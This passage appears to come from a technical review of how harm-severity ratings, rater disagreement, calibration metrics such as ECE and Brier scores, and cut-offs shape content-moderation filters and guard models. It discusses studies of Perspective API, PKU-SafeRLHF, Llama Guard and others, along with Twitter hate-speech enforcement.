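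| | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 2 and 3 | Levels 3 and 4 | Levels 4 and 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater G | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rater H | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If we ignore rating error, G is the stricter rater for a filter that acts on claims graded 3 or higher, because G flags every claim above −1 and H flags only those above 0. H is stricter if the filter acts only on claims graded 4 or higher. If the claims follow a bell curve, the two raters disagree about 34 per cent of them in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. Correcting for average strictness would not reduce this disagreement, because the raters' averages are equal. The operator needs to know where each rater places the boundary that the filter uses.

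After the adjustment, the claim scores had a reliability of 0.76. By the panel formula, two sets of raters would still put about 23 per cent of claims on different sides of the median. Better modelling of how raters use the scale can't remove error or disagreement about which claims are worse.

Mishra and colleagues question whether models of this kind are flexible enough. They cite research showing that people's use of rating scales often breaks the assumption that each rater only adds a constant to the true value or stretches the scale. Their own approach makes fewer assumptions because it lets each rater perceive severity through a different function and does not put raters on a shared scale. But without a shared scale, an operator has no common measure on which to set a cut-off.

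### The costs of missed harm and wrongful blocking

Even perfectly reliable scores would not show where to put the cut-off, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that an item is harmful with probability p. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a harmful item. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

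p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If missing a harmful item is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any item with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If the ratio is reversed, it should block only items with more than a 90 per cent chance. Something like the first ratio might suit a forum for schoolchildren, and something closer to the second might suit a forum for political debate.

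The effect on the number of blocked items can be large. In the next table, the truly harmful items are the 5 per cent with the highest severity, and the filter uses panel scores that follow a bell curve.

| Cost of missed harm to cost of wrongful blocking | Block when the probability of harm is above | Share blocked, reliability 0.68 | Share blocked, reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 13% | 10% |
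| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 to 9 | 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.5% |

When reliability is higher, the three policies block more similar shares of items because fewer items are in doubt. With perfect reliability, all three would block exactly 5 per cent. But someone would first have to decide that the top 5 per cent counts as harmful, and that decision also involves trade-offs.

Suppose that leaving up a comment at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 does 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 units of harm respectively, and that blocking any comment does 5 units. An operator who knew every comment's true level would block levels 4 and 5. If blocking did only 2 units of harm, the operator would block level 3 as well. Raters could agree perfectly about the levels without settling whether blocking does 5 units of harm or 2.

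Under the same costs, the operator may need to block one comment and leave up another with the same average grade. The comment "Someone should run her out of town" received grades of 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, which average 3. If each grade is equally likely to be correct, leaving the comment up has an expected cost of (1 + 1 + 1 + 10 + 30)/5, or 8.6 units, so the operator should block it. A comment that all five raters graded 3 would cost only 3 units and should stay up. A filter trained on average grades would treat the two comments alike.

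Severity ratings don't determine how much each level should count, so someone has to choose the weights. To score whole answers, Kartáč and colleagues weight each claim by its harm level raised to the power of 2.426. They chose this exponent so that level 5 would carry half of the total weight if all five levels were equally common. A level 5 claim therefore counts 1.7 times as much as a level 4 claim and about 50 times as much as a level 1 claim. Another team could use the same grades but consider a wrong drug dose ten times as bad as a wrong choice of treatment, and so choose a different cut-off.

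## What calibration can mean when raters disagree

An operator who weighs missed harm against wrongful blocking needs to know how likely an item is to be harmful. Many filters produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like this probability. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that about 80 per cent of items scored 0.8 turn out to be harmful. When raters disagree, "turn out to be harmful" can mean several things, and a score can be calibrated for one meaning but badly miscalibrated for another.

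### Four meanings of a score of 0.8

A score of 0.8 could be the chance that most of a panel would label the item harmful, the share of people who would call it harmful, the chance that it breaks a written policy, or its severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two invented comments about the town councillor show how far apart these can be. Everyone grades "She is a liar" as mildly harmful, level 2 out of 5. Half of people read "Somebody should pay her a visit tonight" as a threat and grade it 5, while the other half picture a friendly visit and grade it 1. The forum's policy bans threats, including veiled ones, but allows accusations. Trained reviewers would decide 70 per cent of the time that the second comment breaks the policy.

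| What the score means | "She is a liar" | "Somebody should pay her a visit tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of a five-person panel call it harmful | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of people who call it harmful | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it breaks the policy | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Average severity, with level 1 as 0 and level 5 as 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All eight scores are correct, but they lead to different decisions when the cut-off is 0.6. A filter that used either of the first two meanings would flag only the first comment, one that used the policy would flag only the second, and one that used severity would flag neither.

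The first two rows happen to match here, but they usually differ. If 80 per cent of people would call a comment harmful, most members of a random panel of five will call it harmful 94 per cent of the time. For that probability to be 80 per cent, only about 67 per cent of people need to call the comment harmful.

A severity score rates how bad a harm is, so nobody can check it by counting how often something happens. Developers sometimes call such scores calibrated anyway. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model with a "calibrated" risk score from 0 to 100. The researchers had a language model score training items for severity, then rescaled each score to between 0 and 40 if the source dataset had labelled the item safe, or between 40 and 100 if unsafe. A score of 50 therefore became 20 or 70, depending on the label. This slightly improved the match with human severity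 grades, but a score of 80 still does not mean that any outcome occurs 80 per cent of the time.

Probabilities are also a poor substitute for severity. Ding and colleagues tested guard models on prompts and replies that people had sorted into five levels of severity, under a strict policy that allowed only the lowest level, a moderate one that allowed two and a loose one that allowed three. They picked a new cut-off on each model's probability of "unsafe" for each policy. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags):

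F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On prompts, F1 for the guard model Qwen3Guard fell from 83.0 per cent under the strict policy to 67.1 per cent under the loose one. Part of this fall occurred because F1 tends to be lower when unsafe items are rarer, and only a quarter of items were unsafe under the loose policy, compared with half under the strict one. But FlexGuard's F1 fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 per cent, despite the same drop in the share of unsafe items.

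Some of the other results, such as Llama Guard 3's F1 of 66.7 per cent under the strict policy, are worse than they look. A filter that flags everything gets the same score when half of the items are unsafe, so the best available cut-off on Llama Guard 3's probabilities probably flagged every prompt.

### Expected calibration error and the majority label

Researchers usually test calibration with expected calibration error, or ECE. They take the model's probability for whichever label it considers more likely, which they call its confidence, and sort the items into groups with similar confidence. Then they compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

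ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model has a confidence of 0.9 on 100 comments and is right about 75 of them, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on that group is 0.15. A model whose confidence is higher than its accuracy is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, which is usually measured against the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes ECE misleading for items on which people disagree. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would call each of 100 comments harmful and 40 per cent would not. A model that scores every comment 0.6 matches that split exactly. If each comment has enough raters that the majority label is always "harmful", the model's accuracy is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so its ECE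 is 0.4. A model that scores every comment 1.0 has an ECE of zero, although its scores don't reflect any of the disagreement.

The result depends on how many raters label each comment, because smaller panels more often have a majority that differs from the population's.

| Raters per comment | Comments with a "harmful" majority | ECE of the model that gives 0.6 | ECE of the model that gives 1.0 |
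|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.38 | 0.02 |

When each comment is labelled by one random rater, expected calibration error (ECE) is lower for a model that predicts the true share of raters who find the comment harmful than for one that predicts the majority view. Using the majority vote of 101 raters as the label reverses this ranking. Collecting more labels, which normally improves a dataset, therefore makes the model that predicts the true share look worse.

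Baan and colleagues assume that a model is perfectly calibrated if it reproduces people's label distribution. An operator who only wants to predict the verdict of a large panel could reject that assumption. If 60% of people would choose a label, the probability that most of the panel chooses it is about 0.98, so a model that outputs 0.6 is wrong for that purpose. ECE against the majority label is a fair test of a claim about the majority, but it is misleading when someone uses it to test or support a claim about the share of people who would choose a label.

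Their data concern whether one sentence follows from another, not harm. One hundred people labelled each of about 1,500 sentence pairs, which earlier researchers had chosen because raters disagreed on them. A hypothetical model that gave each label a probability equal to its share of the votes had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model, appeared better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14.

Temperature scaling then reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. This method divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 1, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2, they give 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the order stays the same but the model is less confident.

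Scaling greatly improved ECE but only slightly improved how well the predictions matched people's votes. Baan and colleagues measured the mismatch for each sentence pair with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vote shares. The average distance fell from 0.26 to 0.22 after scaling. Scaling produced fewer very poor predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

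Measuring each item separately also catches errors that cancel out within a group. If half of the comments would divide people 90 to 10 and the other half 30 to 70, a model that gives every comment 0.6 matches the average share but is wrong about each one. But this approach needs many ratings per item, and Baan and colleagues caution that one population's label distribution is not universally correct.

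### Calibration tests of guard models

Tests of guard models mostly use a single label for each item. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They converted each model's raw scores for answering "safe" and "unsafe" (or similar words) into probabilities that add up to 1. They left out commercial moderation services, whose scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

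Even the best models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10 per cent, with WildGuard at 14.4 per cent on prompts and MD-Judge at 11.4 per cent on replies. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90 and 100 per cent. Such tightly clustered probabilities make it hard to separate moderate from severe harm, which may be one reason a new cut-off helped so little in Ding and colleagues' test. A model could also classify well but be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent and an ECE of 34.9 per cent.

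*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test covering 13 guard models and seven datasets. It compares existing models with the team's own, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives ECE for five of the models.

| Guard model | Average | Lowest for a dataset | Highest for a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
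| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (largest version) | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) varies much more between datasets than between the models' averages, so a model's average is a poor guide to how well it would be calibrated on a particular platform. The measured error also depends on the method. On the ToxicChat dataset, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8 per cent for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues report 8.0 per cent.

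Some apparent overconfidence may reflect a difference in policy. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode and measured its highest ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On the same dataset, Ding and colleagues found that switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 from 68.5 to 81.0 per cent. The dataset's labels therefore seem to follow a more lenient policy than strict mode. A model can correctly predict that an item breaks a strict policy and still be scored as confidently wrong if the labels follow a lenient one.

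The tests also reveal little about disputed items. Lek and colleagues reduced every dataset to safe and unsafe labels. They kept only the prompts marked "harmless" from a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and dropped those marked "controversial". A low ECE on such data shows that a model's confidence matches the labels, but not that a score of 0.6 means people are divided.

Calibration can also fail when harmful items are rarer in use than in testing. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once with the label "unsafe" and once with "safe". It converts the difference into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless items are equally common. A score of 0.8 means that the text fits "unsafe" four times as well as "safe". If only 1 in 100 items on a platform is harmful, the odds that this text is harmful are 4 × 1/99, which is a probability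 of about 4 per cent rather than 80 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tried several corrections that need no retraining, and highlight two that helped. Temperature scaling worked better for replies. Contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general lean towards one label and needs no labelled examples, worked better for prompts. But tuning a model to majority labels still makes the majority label the target, so the problem that Baan and colleagues describe remains.

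### Predicting how raters divide

Bisharat and colleagues tested how well models can predict the distribution of severity labels. They used the 9,553 bullying comments from Insta-CTSR, on which the five raters were seldom unanimous. They trained 11 models that differed in design or training data, nearly all on majority labels, and scored them on picking the majority level and matching the split in votes.

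The metric for the majority level was macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for mild, moderate and severe comments, which gives the rare severe comments as much weight as the others. The five strongest models scored between 0.68 and 0.70. A single rater scored 0.53 against the majority of the other four, but the comparison favours the models because they were scored against the majority of all five raters.

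The main measure for the division of votes was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. If three raters chose "moderate" and two chose "severe", a model that predicts 100 per cent "moderate" scores 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. A prediction of 10 per cent "mild", 60 per cent "moderate" and 30 per cent "severe" scores 0.02, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

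Models with nearly the same macro-F1 had very different Brier scores. One trained on majority labels had a macro-F1 of 0.685 and a Brier score of 0.294. An otherwise identical model trained on the label distributions had a macro-F1 of 0.696 and a Brier score of 0.155.

Much of the benefit did not require retraining. Bisharat and colleagues started with the majority-trained model and improved it in stages.

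| Stage | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Larger correction, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| The same correction, fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on label distributions, then corrected | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated limit from sampling | 0.069 | 100% |

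The larger correction has 12 adjustable numbers. Unlike a single temperature, it can account for patterns such as this one: when a model predicts "mild", the votes it misses are usually for "moderate" rather than "severe". With this correction, the original model matched the votes better (0.144) than the retrained model without it (0.155). Combining retraining with the correction gave only a small further gain, though this gain appeared in all five training runs.

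The correction worked almost as well when fitted to one label per comment instead of all five, with a Brier score of 0.146. Thousands of single labels together show how often people choose each level when the model makes a given prediction, even though one label can't show how people divide on a particular comment. An operator with one label per item could therefore make this correction, as long as the labels come from individual raters and not from a majority vote or a policy team.

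The limit of 0.069 exists because five votes are only a sample. Even a model that gave the true shares for the whole population would not match them exactly. If q_k is the true share for level k and n people vote, the expected Brier score of such a model is

(1 − Σ q_k²) / n

For a 60/40 split and five raters, this is 0.48/5, or 0.096. Bisharat and colleagues used the observed shares in place of the true ones and averaged over all comments. That makes the limit somewhat too low, because five votes show less disagreement on average than the population they come from. Correcting for this would raise the limit to about 0.086 and the share of the improvement achieved by temperature scaling from 50 to about 54 per cent. The order of the stages would not change.

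Two things limit what the study means for filters. First, Bisharat and colleagues discarded the "not cyberbullying" votes, so if three raters chose "mild" and two chose "not cyberbullying", the target was 100 per cent mild. The predicted shares therefore describe how people grade a comment once they consider it bullying, not how many people consider it bullying. Second, training on label distributions brought no clear benefit on the 487 comments where "severe" was the most common level, which are the ones a filter most needs to catch. After correction, the two versions differed on the most likely level for 19 per cent of comments, but on whether a comment was severe for only 2 per cent.

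Bisharat and colleagues repeated the stages on two other datasets: EPIC, in which raters labelled texts as ironic or not, and ConvAbuse, in which raters graded abuse in conversations with AI systems on five levels. The table shows the share of the possible improvement reached after each stage.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Correction fitted to label distributions | Retraining on label distributions |
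|---|---|---|---|
| Insta-CTSR | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Reducing overconfidence gave the largest improvement on all three datasets, and retraining always added a little more. But the larger correction beat temperature scaling only on Insta-CTSR, and did slightly worse on ConvAbuse. These results support correcting an existing model before retraining it more strongly than they support any particular correction.

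EPIC also records whether each rater was a man or a woman. Men and women called texts ironic about equally often (32 and 30 per cent), but the majority label among men differed from the majority label among women on 26 per cent of texts. Some of those differences could be due to chance if only a few men or women rated each text.

| Model | Brier score, men's labels | Brier score, women's labels |
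|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same model, corrected | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Predictions improved for both groups but remained worse for women, by 0.037 for the corrected model and 0.038 for the one trained on label distributions. A shared model gives one prediction per text. If 80 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women would call a text ironic, a prediction of 60 per cent is wrong by 20 percentage points for both, and moving it closer to one group moves it away from the other. Bisharat and colleagues add that part of the gap may come from sampling, because the limit is higher for a group with fewer or more varied labels. Irony is also less serious than harm, so the gap may differ in size for harm ratings.

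### Whether confidence finds disputed items

An operator can use low model confidence to choose disputed items for human review only if the model is unsure about the same items that divide people. A model may be unsure about slang that every rater understands, or confidently predict "mild" for a comment that half of raters consider severe.

In Insta-CTSR, the model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed. The rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.12, and the model's uncertainty identified disputed comments with an AUROC of 0.54. AUROC is the probability that a random disputed comment gets a higher uncertainty score than a random undisputed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Correcting the model's probabilities did not help much, because correction can make them match the average split of votes across thousands of comments without identifying which comments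 will divide people. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because five votes are a noisy measure of disagreement.

The models that Zhang and Çöltekin trained specifically to predict disagreement from text did better, though not well. Predicting the variance of the grades directly worked about as well as calculating it from a predicted label distribution.

The model's low confidence was more useful than rater disagreement for finding its mistakes. Bisharat and colleagues simulated sending 30 per cent of comments to people and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 77.0 per cent when they sent the least confident predictions and 75.0 per cent when they sent the comments on which raters had actually disagreed most. Combining the two measures gave 77.2 per cent, which was not clearly better than confidence alone.

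This result is less decisive than it seems, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. An operator who wants people to review disputed comments because the majority may be wrong or unfair can't use this measure to tell whether the review was worthwhile. Bisharat and colleagues recommend using confidence to choose which comments people review and showing reviewers the predicted label distribution, but they did not test whether this improves reviewers' decisions.

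Disagreement between several AI judges may be a better guide. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset to five copies of one language model. They told each copy to emphasise a different concern, such as harm, free expression or the law, and asked it to decide whether to keep or remove each comment and explain why. They then tried to identify the quarter of comments on which human raters had disagreed most.

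| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| How evenly the five decisions were divided | 0.66 |
| How much the five explanations differed | 0.68 |
| Decisions and explanations combined | 0.72 |
| A model trained on 200 comments with human disagreement scores | 0.73 |

Stated confidence did better on the hate speech sample than the model's uncertainty did on Insta-CTSR, but the tasks differ. The hate speech sample includes plainly harmless comments, and separating those from disputed comments is easier than finding disputed comments among ones that most raters consider bullying.

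The combined signal sorts comments by whether at least four of the five copies made the same decision and whether their explanations were similar. Human disagreement was highest, averaging 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the explanations were similar but the decisions differed. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that these copies used the same features of a comment but weighed them differently, as people with different values might.

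Other results fit that account less well. Human disagreement averaged 0.59 when the copies agreed for similar reasons, which should indicate a clear case, but only 0.34 when they agreed for different reasons. The first group had just 41 comments, so this difference may be chance. The copies also split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, while tossing five coins for each comment would produce about 625 such splits. Instructions to favour removal or free expression probably produced many of these splits, regardless of what the comment said. The combined signal lost its advantage when all five copies had the same instructions.

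Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that human disagreement may come from missing context or careless ratings as well as from values. Like Bisharat and colleagues, they did not test their method with working moderators. The method also requires five model replies per comment, which would be expensive for a filter that screens every post.

### What a calibration claim has to name

We can't test the claim that a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of harm until somebody specifies who judges harm and how. A testable version might read: "In March 2026, we showed adults in the United States a random sample of forum comments with scores between 0.75 and 0.85 and asked whether each was harmful. They answered yes 80 per cent of the time." If a written policy defines harm, the claim might read: "Trained reviewers who applied the March 2026 version of our policy removed 80 per cent of these comments."

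A calibration claim has to specify the rater population because a score can be right on average and wrong for every group in that population. The same score would also be too high or too low for a panel with a different mix of groups.

A calibration claim has to give the question raters were asked, because small changes in wording change the answers. In the DIVE image ratings, the gap between Black and White raters was smaller when they were asked how harmful other people would find an image. The claim should also say whether the outcome was one person's answer or a panel's majority. If 80 per cent of raters would call an item harmful, there is a 94 per cent chance that a majority of a five-person panel would do so.

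If a score predicts whether content breaches a policy, any claim that the score is calibrated has to name the policy and its version. A model calibrated for a policy that removes only severe harm will give scores that are too low for a policy that also removes mild harm, even if reviewers apply both policies perfectly.

The date matters because language, standards and the mix of content change. The Insta-CTSR comments date from 2013 to 2015, and a model calibrated on them may misjudge newer slang. Even if people's standards stayed the same, a surge of harmless comments containing a phrase that used to signal abuse would make the old scores too high.

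## Cut-offs in deployed filters

Jigsaw comes close to naming a checkable outcome for Perspective API, its free service that scores comments from 0 to 1. According to the documentation, as quoted on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

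Crowd workers label the comments used to train Perspective. According to a copy of its documentation on modsys, between 3 and 10 of them tag each comment, and the share who call it toxic becomes its label. Perspective's toxicity score is therefore the probability that a reader would call a comment toxic, not how severe it is. Its separate score for severe toxicity is also a probability.

The same documentation suggests 0.7 or 0.9 as cut-offs for social scientists studying harassment to try, and describes these as similar to the cut-offs used in moderation. If the scores are accurate, a filter with a cut-off of 0.7 will act on some comments that three people in ten would not call toxic.

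Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have relied heavily on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that used or criticised it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data.

Operators can't simply carry their cut-offs over to another model. Detoxify, an open alternative, also outputs probabilities, but a cut-off of 0.7 may flag far more comments on one model than on another. Users who asked about a replacement on the forum of Discourse, which makes discussion software, were pointed towards general-purpose language models, which may not produce a score.

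Google's cloud moderation service also returns probabilities. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* warns that these scores show confidence that content belongs to a category, not how severe the content is. It compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might score higher, although many people would consider the second more violent. A cut-off between the two scores would then flag only the milder sentence. Google Cloud does not recommend a particular cut-off and tells operators to test what level of blocking suits their use.

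### Three severity levels in training data

Training a filter to grade severity requires data with severity labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents 265,000 pairs of prompts and AI replies, about half of them unsafe. Raters sorted the unsafe pairs into three severity levels.

| Level | Definition, shortened | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slight discomfort or limited impact, legal, and people can deal with it themselves | 13.5% |
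| Moderate | serious harm to individuals, possibly including death, that needs government or professional help | 72.5% |
| Severe | harm to whole groups that needs a national or international response | 14% |

These levels mostly measure the scale of the harm. A filter that blocked only severe replies would allow a reply that helped a user kill one person, because the death of an individual counts as moderate.

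The guidelines are also inconsistent in places. In one example, a reply advises a pupil to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. This is labelled minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, but the definition of minor harm requires it to be legal. Raters who followed the definition would choose a higher level than those who followed the example.

Ji and colleagues found that people labelled inconsistently even after extensive training, so they showed raters a suggested label and an explanation from GPT-4. Pairwise agreement among GPT-4, the crowd workers, the quality control team, the project manager and the researchers then ranged from 82 to 88 per cent. Ji and colleagues give no separate figure for severity. Agreement is likely to be higher than it would be among independent raters, because everyone could see the same suggestion and GPT-4 helped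 decide which batches of labels to accept.

A model trained on the data separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93 per cent accuracy, but was less reliable on severity. It correctly labelled 47 per cent of the minor pairs, 85 per cent of the moderate ones and 64 per cent of the severe ones. If the test set had the same mix of levels as the full dataset, the model chose the right level for about 77 per cent of unsafe pairs, compared with 72.5 per cent for always answering "moderate".

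The researchers also tested four existing filters on whether a pair was safe or unsafe.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Perspective API | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Ji and colleagues' model | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Much of the difference probably comes from what each filter looks for. Perspective detects rude comments, so it can miss polite instructions for bribing an official. The researchers' own model also had the advantage of training on data from the same source. Lower cut-offs would have raised recall for the OpenAI and Perspective filters but would not have made them measure the same kind of harm.

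Ji and colleagues trained another model on people's comparisons and safety labels. Comparisons alone can't supply a cut-off, so the training also used the labels to push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. In a later check, this cut-off fell between 3 and 4 on a human safety scale where grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe.

### Perspective scores and the views of 17,280 people

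For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The study is still one of the largest direct comparisons between a deployed filter's scores and the ratings of the people it is meant to serve. The survey dates from around 2020, so its results describe an old version of that filter, Perspective.

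Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". That averages about 31 ratings per person, so some people must have completed the 20-comment survey more than once. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the comments. The share would be lower for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose more comments from the score ranges that had divided raters in a pilot.

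In the pilot, five people rated each of 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of Perspective's scale. The table shows the pilot results alongside the share of comments in the main survey with a median rating of "moderately toxic" or higher.

| Perspective score | Agreement in pilot | Share of main sample | Toxic in main survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 82% | 5% | 5% |
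| 0.2–0.3 | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 76% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 71% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 65% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 68% | 15% | 24% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 65% | 20% | unclear |
| 0.8–0.9 | 76% | 10% | 37% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80% | 5% | 51% |

The last column comes from the accuracy Kumar and colleagues report for a cut-off of 0.75. The figure for 0.7–0.8 is unclear because the cut-off falls inside that band.

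Average toxicity rose with the score, but the scores were much too high as probabilities. In the top band, 51 per cent of comments had a median rating of at least "moderately toxic", which the paper's introduction describes less exactly as only half of participants agreeing with Perspective. If nine out of ten people considered a comment toxic, most members of a panel of five would almost always rate it toxic.

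Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted "slightly toxic" comments as harmless, while Perspective's raters may have tagged them as toxic. The pilot classed every band above 0.7 as toxic overall, so it may have used a broader definition of "toxic" than the main survey.

Other errors came from the scores themselves. Perspective scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although all five raters found it harmless. Of the 100 comments it overrated most, 82 contained profanity that raters did not mind. Of the 100 it underrated most, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Moving the cut-off can't correct both kinds of error, because raising it misses more attacks and lowering it flags more harmless swearing.

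The survey also covered which comments people would remove, a question most severity studies leave out. Raters did not want to see 37 per cent of the comments they considered at least slightly toxic. In 70 per cent of the cases where they wanted a comment hidden from themselves, they also wanted it removed for everyone. But 30 per cent of participants never chose to remove a comment for everyone, even though a tenth of those had given at least one comment the highest severity grade, "extremely toxic".

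Some groups of raters were stricter than others. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic changed the odds that a rater would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | not important | × 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | not LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | has not | × 1.48 |
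| Parent | not a parent | × 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | 35–44 | × 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | not a minority | × 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | has not | × 0.78 |

If a rater who considers religion unimportant would call 25 per cent of comments toxic, an otherwise similar rater who considers it very important would call about 38 per cent toxic. Ratings did not differ clearly between men and women or between liberals and conservatives.

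### Cut-offs fitted to individuals and groups

Kumar and colleagues report relative gains in accuracy of 86 per cent from fitting the cut-off to each person and 22 per cent from fitting it to groups. With one cut-off for everyone, the filter matched what people wanted to see 37 per cent of the time. Personal cut-offs raised this to an average of 68 per cent.

The shared cut-off was an unusually poor baseline. The researchers chose it to maximise F1, which ignores comments that the filter correctly passes, and several cut-offs from 0.18 to 0.49 gave the same result. A cut-off of 0.18 would flag about 91 per cent of the sample. Combined with the reported precision of 0.35, this implies that people did not want to see about 36 per cent of the comments. If so, a filter that flagged nothing would have matched their wishes about 64 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the personal cut-offs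 did.

The accuracy figure for personal cut-offs is probably also too high. The paper describes choosing each person's cut-off from the same ratings used to measure accuracy, and mentions no separate test set. With only a few dozen ratings per person, some of the apparent fit will be luck. Anyone who rejected no comments got a cut-off of 1.0, which matches their answers almost by definition. For 21.6 per cent of people, the best cut-off was zero, so the filter would have hidden every comment.

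The figure for group cut-offs is even less well supported. The paper's introduction gives an improvement of 22 per cent, but the largest in its results is 20.6 per cent, for cut-offs fitted to age groups, which raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.44. Cut-offs fitted to political outlook or LGBTQ+ identity did not improve accuracy, and those fitted to race made it slightly worse. Even with these problems, fitting cut-offs to individuals worked much better than fitting them to groups, as one would expect if most disagreement is between people in the same group.

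### Rater agreement and review on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from a complete day of Twitter in September 2022, whereas Kumar and colleagues oversampled disputed comments. The tweets came from samples in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy.

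Raters agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 overall and a range from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Two raters then divided the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. This higher value is not proof that violence is easier to recognise than hate, because it covers only tweets already labelled hateful. One researcher also reviewed every tweet that at least one rater had called hateful, so the final labels are more consistent than the kappa of 0.50 suggests but depend heavily on that person's reading of the policy.

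Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent hate was no more likely to be gone than other hate. After adjusting for other features of the tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but there was no clear difference between hateful and neutral tweets.

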